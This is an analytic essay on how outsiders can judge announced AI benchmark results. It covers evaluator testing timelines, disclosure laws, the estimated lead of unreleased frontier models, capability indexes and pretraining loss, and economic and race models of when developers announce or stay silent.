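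Even perfect proof of which model wrote an answer would leave most of the problems with benchmark scores in place. A developer could generate 1,000 answers, discard 999 and prove that its model wrote the one it kept. It could also have trained that model on the test. The proof is therefore most useful when an outside tester controls the questions and counts the attempts.

### How long outside evaluators get

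Evaluators who test a model before release often have a week or two. The table gives examples from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen. SecureBio is a group that tests for biological risks.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Testing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
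| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures suggest that testing time hasn't grown steadily as models have become more capable. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, the longest documented period among recent models. The figures may not be typical, because many developers don't disclose how long testers had. Miclchen also compiled them with an AI model and checked only some by hand.

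Short testing periods limit what evaluators can conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment.

Testers may also get a different version from the one customers receive. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Testing in the last weeks before a release can come too late to check a score the developer announced months earlier, as OpenAI did with o3.

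Some evaluators can now examine more than the model itself. METR has carried out an assessment inside Anthropic, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. As the article's title suggests, such access is useful only if it produces findings that others can rely on.

### What developers must publish by law

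California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deal mainly with safety. None requires a developer to explain how it got a benchmark score it announces before release.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their assessments of those risks, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Letting someone use a model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a developer that announced a score in December and released the model in April wouldn't have to publish a report on it until April.

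Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview to organizations for their own security work probably counts as deployment, even though the public couldn't use the model. SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. That ban might cover a claim about the ability of a model the public can't use to carry out cyberattacks, but it is unlikely to cover a score on a mathematics exam.

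The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It wouldn't require them to disclose how many attempts or how much computing they used to get a benchmark score, because an exaggerated score is not a safety incident.

The EU code, from July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send regulators a report on a model with systemic risk around the time they put it on the EU market, so the report may not be due when a developer has only announced the model. They have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so regulators may see much more of the results than the public does. According to miclchen, at least 20 business days is appropriate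 for most model evaluations under the code, which is longer than any testing time in the table.

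## How far ahead of public models are the unreleased ones?

The best unreleased models are probably between a few weeks and a few months ahead of the best public ones, though outsiders know the dates for only a handful of cases, and the lead varies by ability. In mid-2026, Anthropic had an internal model that was three weeks to a month ahead on a broad capability index but much further ahead on a test of AI research. An expensive score on a single benchmark can take longer to match. Public models took up to a year to beat the o3 preview's best result on ARC-AGI-1.

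### Three intervals

After a developer announces a score, outsiders can time three later events:

- The release interval ends when the developer offers the public a model under the same name.
- The matching lag ends when any public model equals the score.
- The rival lag ends when a competitor's public model equals it.

The released version of a model may be weaker than the preview version, so it can take until long after the release for a public model to match the preview's results. The table gives the three intervals for the best documented cases.

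| Result and announcement date | Release interval | Matching lag | Rival lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1, December 20, 2024 | 117 days | at most 356 days (GPT-5.2 Pro) | about 11 months, on ARC-AGI-2 only (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Google's Olympiad gold, July 21, 2025 | 11 days | about 4 months (DeepSeekMath-V2) | about 4 months (DeepSeekMath-V2) |
| Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Pro, April 7, 2026 | no public release | 63 days (Claude Fable 5) | more than 63 days |
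| Mythos Preview on hacking tests, April 7, 2026 | no public release | about 23 days (GPT-5.5) | about 23 days (GPT-5.5) |

The release interval is the easiest of the three to measure, but it is a poor guide to when the public gets a model that performs as well as the one announced. OpenAI released o3 after 117 days, but the released version never came close to the preview's 87.5%. ARC Prize measured 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, almost a year after the o3 announcement. That gap is an upper limit on the delay, since another public model may have reached 87.5% a little earlier.

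The time rivals took to match o3 is less certain because it was measured on the harder ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about twice what ARC Prize had estimated for the o3 preview. An earlier rival could have matched that estimate with a much lower score than Opus 4.5's, so the lag may have been shorter than 11 months.

For the Olympiad result, the lag depends on how much help a public model may have. If a scaffold is allowed, there was no lag, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was already on sale when Google announced its gold medal, and it solved the same five problems with Huang and Yang's scaffold. The model Google released 11 days after the announcement reached only bronze level. The first open-weight model to match the result seems to have been DeepSeekMath-V2, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek published in late November 2025. DeepSeek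 reported that the model had solved five of the six problems.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which was also the ability a rival matched soonest. Willison (2026) noted on April 30 that the UK AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities, and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?* gives scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. It also finds that Mythos Preview's results on CyberGym and a Microsoft benchmark fell almost exactly on the existing trend.

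GPT-5.5 scored slightly below Mythos Preview on CyberGym, so on a strict reading the lag continued. The tie may also not hold for newer checkpoints of Mythos Preview, one of which was the first model to solve both of the institute's simulated networks.

### When to start the clock

These intervals all start with an announcement, but a company can use a model internally well before announcing it. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, 42 days before the company announced it. Counting from that date, the public waited 65 days for GPT-5.5 and 105 days, instead of 63, for an equally good programming model.

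METR uses a similar starting point when it compares Anthropic's models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR recorded the day each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. This puts models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold.

The 105-day count starts with the first internal version, which may have been less capable than the one that produced the announced scores, so it is an upper estimate of how long the public waited for that level of ability. The 63-day count leaves out any time the finished model spent in internal use.

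### Anthropic's numbered models

Anthropic has disclosed more about its internal models than most developers have. Its second risk report, published on August 14, 2026, describes two unreleased models without naming them. The report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* summarizes Anthropic's description of two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even inside the company. Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and Anthropic intended it for internal use only. Anthropic said Model 2 was a noticeable improvement, but smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

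Model 2's lead looks small on one measure and much larger on another. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimated to be about a month of progress. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

The 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is the relevant one for the public, because Claude Fable 5 shares Mythos 5's underlying model. But part of that lead may reflect a weak result for Mythos 5, which scored below its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on this test. The lead over Mythos Preview was eight points.

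Mowshowitz guessed that the index understated Model 2 because Anthropic hadn't bothered to train a research tool in many general skills. If so, the two measurements are compatible, because a company can build a model that is far ahead at helping with its own research but only slightly ahead at everything else.

### From index points to weeks

Dividing a lead on the index by the number of points that the best models gain per year gives the lead in years. dprkay (2026) did this in *dprkay's Shortform*, using a chart from METR's later assessment of Anthropic and a trend of 29 points a year. Two of the internal models in the chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, were 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress. A lead of four points would be about seven weeks.

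The estimated lead time depends on the trend, and the month that Mowshowitz gave for a similar lead implies a slower one. METR's main analysis found that Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If 29 points a year is that faster pace, the old pace was about 15. METR's other ways of modeling task difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, according to Brinsa, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Under those assumptions, the trend would be between 17 and 44 points a year, and a four-point lead would equal five to twelve weeks.

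Because scores now rise about twice as fast, the gap in capability between unreleased and public models could double even if the lead in weeks stays the same. A seven-week lead amounted to about two points at the old pace and amounts to about four at the new one.

The AECI can't be checked against Epoch's public index, the ECI. According to an unofficial summary titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added its own benchmarks. The AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the two datasets, so AECI and ECI scores are not on the same scale. Outsiders can use the AECI to compare Anthropic's models with one another, but not to compare Model 2 with, say, an OpenAI model on Epoch's public list.

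### Why a nearly full index hides a lead

Capability indexes of this kind use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In a simple version, a model with ability θ gets this share of a benchmark with difficulty d right:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of ability raises its score to 73%, a gain of 23 points. But a model already four units above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and another unit raises this only to 99.3%, a gain of about one point that can be hard to distinguish from noise.

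In principle, the formula corrects for this by treating a small gain near the top as a large gain in ability, but errors in the benchmark limit how high a model can score. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 98%. The formula will give it the same ability as a model only four units above the benchmark's difficulty, and only harder benchmarks can separate the two.

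ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish them. If many of the benchmarks in the index were in a similar state, Model 2's true lead was larger than 1.5 points.

Testers can add new benchmarks as models approach the maximum scores on old ones, but this may cause a different distortion. dprkay suspects that the index tends to produce straight lines because people design benchmarks in response to what current models can do. He also notes that the error bars are very large, so leads of one or two points could be partly chance.

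### What METR saw and what the public got

The fullest outside account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and interviews with researchers. Brinsa points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Its findings about them are therefore based on Anthropic's own measurements.

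Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and easily graded results. The team said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) compares METR's estimate of 1.9 with an earlier one of about 1.7 from an Anthropic system card. He attributes the increase to the addition of unreleased internal models. He argues that the internal models that came after Mythos Preview make it hard to believe that it was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old speed, though one could believe this from the public models alone.

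dprkay redrew the chart in several ways and was less convinced. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fitted the data well. He kept the jump because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, a public model. METR itself cautioned that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later speedup look larger than it was. The chart supports some acceleration on either account, but it can't fix the rate precisely enough to turn a small lead into an exact number of weeks.

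Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

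Mowshowitz says the missing material includes an analysis of what might slow AI research down. dprkay quotes an interview in which an Anthropic researcher gives a favored explanation for the acceleration, but everything about it is blacked out except that it is a "non-AI factor". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. Brinsa reports that METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

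METR could also compare the public version of the August risk report with a private one. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it said there that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but public readers couldn't tell how close to two that estimate was.

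In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement in November, almost four months after July 15.

### What pretraining loss adds

OpenAI disclosed a different kind of measurement on November 22, 2026: a model's loss on text it hasn't seen. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and its loss measures how badly it does this. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p. The overall loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens, and lower is better.

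Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should use log-perplexity to compare their models and agree on safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of his figures, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

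Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, so they put the speedup at about seven times. Their chart also shows an internal OpenAI model, but they left it out of the fit. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

A difference in loss is hard to convert into a lead in time because the result depends on the slope. An unreleased model with a loss 0.01 lower than a public one would be about three weeks ahead at the recent rate, but more than five months ahead at the earlier rate.

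The cause of the change in slope is also disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that delayed research explains most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw writes, and then released a backlog of improvements at once in a model code-named Spud, around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once the company had solved its pretraining problems, it could also use the computing capacity that had accumulated. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

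OpenAI's figures give this objection some support. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, which is more than the earlier trend line fell over its roughly three years. Most of the progress before 2026 therefore seems to have come at the very beginning, with little improvement between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. A backlog would produce this pattern of a long flat stretch followed by a sudden fall.

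But OpenAI's delays can't explain a similar change at Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, includes Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR thought Anthropic's loss had also begun falling faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than OpenAI's. It may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The backlog probably explains some of OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, but perhaps not all of it. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so outsiders can't use the curves to tell which company is ahead.

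### Similar loss, different ability

Even a perfectly comparable loss figure would miss much of an unreleased model's lead because, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't measure any later gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI also acknowledges that reasoning step by step doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

Someone who sees only a developer's loss trend can miss almost all of the improvement from one model to another, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. On the trend that Cotra and Denain fitted, loss would have fallen by only about 0.02 in those 11 months. Yet GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, while the released o3 scored up to 60.8%.

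Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the effect more systematically in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So about half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov wasn't sure that the result would hold for the leading closed models.

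A developer could therefore have an unreleased model with the same loss as its public one and still be far ahead, if it had trained the unreleased model much longer with reinforcement learning. Comparing losses can also exaggerate the lead, because a new base model can have a record low loss months before the developer has trained it to do anything useful.

AI companies and ordinary users also differ in their access to computing, which neither the index nor the loss fully captures. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who wrote that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users. The figure is rough, but the faster version of its Olympiad model that Google released performed at bronze level rather than gold, which is consistent with the general point.

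### Models that developers never release

Model 2 shows a weakness in all three intervals. Anthropic didn't plan to sell it, so it has no release interval. It also had no launch announcement for outsiders to count from.

Mowshowitz lists several plausible reasons for keeping such a model internal. It might be too specialized to sell or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might worry that it would speed up other developers. The reason affects estimates of the gap. A specialized model may never have had much of a lead in the abilities that customers want, while a model held back as dangerous is likely to be ahead in the abilities that prompted the decision.

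If developers withhold more of their best models, the average delay before release will become misleading, because it counts only released models. Suppose a company builds ten models, releases six after two months each and never releases the other four. The average delay is two months, however capable the other four are. The average could even fall if the company stopped releasing the models that needed the longest safety work, although the public would be further behind than before.

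The matching lag is a more reliable measure, because a rival's public model can end it even if the original developer releases nothing. GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability within weeks. But outsiders can recognize a match only if they know the unreleased model's score. For Model 2, they had to wait for the August risk report, which described the company's models as of a month earlier.

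## Why announce early, what does silence mean, and how do rivals react?

Developers announce results from unreleased models to attract customers, investors and recruits, to get credit before a rival does, and sometimes to warn the public. They keep quiet to protect their methods, for safety, or to avoid speeding up a race. An announcement is therefore only modest evidence that a developer has a practical model, and a short silence is hardly evidence of anything. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for ten days before either told the public. Whether knowing about rivals' results helps developers slow down probably depends on whether they have agreed on limits.

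### Reasons to announce early

Economists studied early announcements long before AI companies made them. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) looks at products, such as computer systems, that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones. The first people to switch to a new system suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so a better system can fail because nobody wants to switch first.

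An early announcement can lead some buyers to wait for the new system. Suppose 100 people a month buy an old system, and a rival system will launch in three months. Without an announcement, the old system gains another 300 users before the launch. If the rival is announced now and all 300 wait, the new system starts with those 300 buyers instead. Farrell and Saloner showed that an early announcement can decide which system wins. They also showed that users as a whole may be worse off, because people who already own the old system are stuck with it while new buyers choose its rival.

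AI models fit this theory only partly. A customer can often switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code, and gains little when others use the same one. But businesses build tools and habits around one supplier and sign contracts with it. OpenAI's preview of o3-mini, about six weeks before its planned release, gave businesses choosing a supplier a reason to wait.

Announcing early can also hurt the developer's sales, because customers may put off buying its current product. People call this the Osborne effect, after a computer maker whose sales reputedly collapsed in 1983 once it talked about its next machines. The danger is smaller for AI subscriptions, since a subscriber often gets the new model without paying again.

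Investors and recruits care about what a company will be able to do later, so a result can impress them even if no product will follow. Developers rarely admit to announcing results for this reason, and how much it matters to them is a guess. Their wish for credit is easier to see. Whoever publishes a mathematical discovery first gets most of the prestige, and the 2025 dispute over when OpenAI could announce its Olympiad score shows how much a few days can matter.

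Some announcements are partly warnings. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview alerted the public to the model's hacking ability weeks before a comparable model went on general sale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argues more broadly that the public needs more information while the world considers slowing AI development. It gives figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

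Rivals can learn a good deal from an announcement about the work behind a result. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described an unreleased model's progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's relevant zeros lie on the line where all of them would lie if the hypothesis is true, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. A staff member who was not a mathematician had prompted it, mostly with encouragement. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself.

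The work took 31 million output tokens. At an assumed price of $100 per million, that is about $3,100, so a rival could conclude that the result had not required an enormous budget. The same post could easily have misled a rival about what would come next. Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which could suggest that a proof was far off, but Alpöge and Claude had one by November.

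### Reasons to keep quiet

Rivals can learn from an announcement even if it contains no technical details. If a company shows that its model can solve a certain kind of problem, others know that the problem is solvable and that the approach is worth funding. A developer that is ahead may therefore prefer to say nothing.

It can be hard to tell whether a company is withholding information for commercial or safety reasons. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other developers. A company could give that explanation because it wanted to protect its lead or because it feared speeding up a dangerous technology, and both motives may well have applied.

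Safety can also be a more immediate reason to hold back a hacking result. Publishing it shows attackers what is now possible and gives them a reason to try to steal the model. A developer may want to give software makers time to fix the flaws the model exploited first.

Developers often stay silent simply because the work isn't ready. They may still be checking a result, writing it up or deciding whether it matters. Rivals can't tell which from the silence alone.

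### Why silence should expose the weakest developer

In separate papers published in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that silence can reveal as much as an announcement. Suppose three developers have tested their unreleased models and the true scores are 90, 70 and 50. Outsiders know these three scores but not which developer has which. Each developer wants outsiders to think well of its model. It can publish its score at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie.

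If all three developers say nothing, outsiders will estimate 70 for each, the average. The developer with 90 does better by publishing. Outsiders then know that the remaining scores are 70 and 50, so they estimate 60 for each silent developer, and the one with 70 publishes too. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves one silent developer, and everyone knows its score is 50.

The argument breaks down if publishing also harms the developer. Suppose publishing helps competitors so much that a developer will publish only if doing so raises outsiders' estimate by more than 15 points. The developer with 90 still publishes, because it gains 20. The one with 70 would gain only 10, so it stays silent, and outsiders estimate 60 for both it and the weakest developer. Robert Verrecchia published a theory of this kind in 1983, about companies whose disclosures would help their competitors.

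Ronald Dye gave a different reason in 1985, which works even if publishing costs nothing. Outsiders may not know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose there are three more developers that haven't run the test, and that their models would score 70 on average. The developers with 90 and 70 publish as before. Four are now silent, and outsiders estimate their scores like this:

(50 + 70 + 70 + 70) / 4 = 65

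The developer that scored 50 is better off saying nothing, because outsiders can't tell it apart from developers that have no score. The developer that scored 70 still publishes, since 70 is more than 65.

Dye's argument explains missing benchmark scores well. For example, the missing GPQA Diamond scores for the Indian models Param2 and Krutrim-2 probably hurt their makers less than bad scores would have.

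It explains less about why a developer would hide a whole model, because a developer with no unreleased model usually trails one with a strong unreleased model. Suppose the three extra developers have only their public models, which would score 40. The four silent developers would then average 42.5, so the one with 50 would do better to publish. If a developer hides a strong model anyway, the likelier reason is that announcing it would hurt the developer or be dangerous. Before the August risk report, outsiders would have been wrong to take Anthropic's silence about Model 2 as a sign of weakness.

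### What a rival should infer

Suppose a developer has a model that can reach a certain score, and a rival wants to know whether the model is practical to run or reaches that score only at enormous cost. The rival initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is practical (all numbers here are invented). It also thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer would announce the score if the model is practical, and a 25% chance if only a costly version exists.

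The calculation is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary developers in the same position:

| | Announce | Stay silent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practical model | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Costly version only | 175 | 525 | 700 |
| Total | 325 | 675 | 1,000 |
| Share with a practical model | 46% | 22% | 30% |

An announcement raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the model is not the costly kind from 30% to 46%, and silence lowers it to 22%. Even after an announcement, the model is slightly more likely to be the costly kind. These revisions follow Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence.

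The result depends on how much more likely one kind of developer is to announce than the other. If both were equally likely, the rival would learn nothing. The inference would reverse if developers with practical models preferred to use them quietly for their own research. Suppose such developers announced 25% of the time, and those with only a costly version announced 50% of the time. An announcement would lower the rival's estimate that the developer has a practical model to 18%, and silence would raise it to 39%.

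Rivals can judge a result better if the developer also discloses how it ran the model. For example, they could see from ARC Prize's token counts for the o3 preview how much extra computing its best score had taken. They also know what their own internal models cost to run, which most outsiders don't.

A long silence is stronger evidence than a short one that a developer has nothing to announce. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has solved a famous problem. If the developer has solved it, there is a 5% chance that it will say so within ten days and a 90% chance within a year. If it hasn't, it will never announce a solution. Ten days of silence lower the rival's estimate only from 30% to 29%, but a year of silence lowers it to 4%.

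### Two refutations in one day

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and the task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets all of them. With n switches, there are 2^n possible settings. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that any algorithm for this problem must take time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume this or something stronger.

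An internal Claude model found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT on October 16, 2026, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI's model found one the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Neither company told the public for another ten days. The table lists the events that followed in California time because both companies are based there.

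| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 16 | Internal models at both companies find a refutation |
| October 26, no later than 5:13 p.m. | OpenAI announces its result |
| October 26, 10:12 p.m. | Anthropic's paper appears on Hexagon, a site for mathematics papers |

OpenAI made its announcement no later than Pearl's (2026) Gizmodo article about it, *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*. Anthropic's paper is dated October 27 because Hexagon's clock is seven hours ahead of California's. In California, the paper appeared on October 26, about five hours after Pearl's article. Anthropic may have published its claim elsewhere slightly earlier.

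OpenAI's announcement probably affected when Anthropic published, but it may not have affected whether Anthropic published at all. The paper mentions OpenAI's claim, so Anthropic must have finished this version after learning of it. But the paper has 92 references and comes with a Lean proof, and Anthropic's researchers had worked with Claude on the presentation. They had presumably done most of this before the announcement.

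Both companies stayed silent for ten days even though each had a refutation. OpenAI, at least, had an ordinary reason for waiting. Novaknown cites a report in Science that the first version of OpenAI's refutation was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

OpenAI had also been arranging for outside experts to study the work. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it asked experts to act as "shepherds", who organize groups to understand the results. For this result it recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers. Involving experts before publication makes a result more useful to other researchers, but it takes time, during which a rival could publish first.

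Both companies left some work unfinished. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its paper, although the slower one also refutes the hypothesis. The running times in both Lean proofs are for a theoretical kind of computer, while those in the papers are for a model of an ordinary one. On November 6, Carlos Toledo, who worked independently of both companies, reported checks that connected the two. A developer without a rival could have done this work before publishing.

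Neither company is likely to have published to attract buyers for the algorithm. The number of steps is 2 raised to a power, and in both papers that power is at most a constant times this quantity:

n log log n / √(log n)

The hypothesis fails because this grows more slowly than n, but the advantage appears extremely slowly. With natural logarithms, the factor multiplying n is about 0.71 for a million switches and still 0.63 for a trillion. Scientific credit and what the result suggests about future models are more plausible motives for announcing early.

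What a rival could learn depended on the results it already had. Anthropic had its own refutation, so it had good reason to believe OpenAI's claim immediately. A third company learned that the problem was solvable and that at least two competitors had already solved it. It could also work out from the 14 million tokens that Anthropic's successful run had been cheap, at about $1,400 if tokens cost $100 per million, but it couldn't tell how much computing had gone into other attempts.

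The shared date suggests that the two companies' best models were close in this kind of mathematics, though one coincidence can't show how close. Outsiders also can't verify the date of October 16. A developer could solve this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of its proof on the day it finds it. The hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the proof's contents, but anyone could check that it matched the proof once the proof was published. This would protect a claim to have been first and remove one reason to rush.

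### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

If developers cut back on safety to stay ahead, information about a rival's progress could be dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

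In the simplest version, two teams each consider losing the race as bad as a disaster, and both know that one leads in capability by an amount d. If the leader chooses a safety level above d, the other team can win by choosing a level lower by slightly more than d. If the leader chooses exactly d, the other team would need a safety level below zero to win, which is impossible. The leader therefore chooses d, or full safety if d is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 20% with a lead of 0.8 and 90% with a lead of 0.1.

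Now suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose the same safety level, s, so each wins half the time. If one team raises its level by a tiny amount ε, its expected payoff rises by ε/2, because its AI is slightly safer in the half of cases where it wins. But it also wins slightly less often, which lowers its expected payoff by ε × s/μ. The two effects balance when s = μ/2, so both teams choose that level, up to a maximum of 1.

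If each team knows only its own capability, the balance comes at s = x/2 for the values of μ used here. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information increases the danger. But the danger jumps from the first row to the second because teams learn their own capabilities, and real developers already test their own models. A public announcement moves them from the second row to the third. In this version, that raises the danger from 33% to 42% when capabilities vary widely, and doesn't change it when they vary less.

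These are averages, and what an announcement reveals matters more than whether it reveals anything. News that one team is far ahead makes the race safer, because the leader has time to be careful, while news that the teams are nearly level makes it much more dangerous. On this reasoning, the race becomes more dangerous when two companies refute the same hypothesis on the same day, because each learns that the other is close.

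*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later paper by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, allows for chance in who wins the race and finds that more information doesn't always make the race more dangerous. In the earlier model, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. If luck also plays a part, the same cut only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, so teams have less reason to make it.

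These race models assume a single race with one winner and teams that can't make agreements. Developers in 2026, however, release AI models repeatedly, can recover from falling behind and can talk to each other. The race models help show how openness could do harm, but their percentages are not forecasts.

### The case for shared measurements

In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic argued for telling rivals more. Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss and proposed it as a basis for shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the standards were needed urgently enough to justify this.

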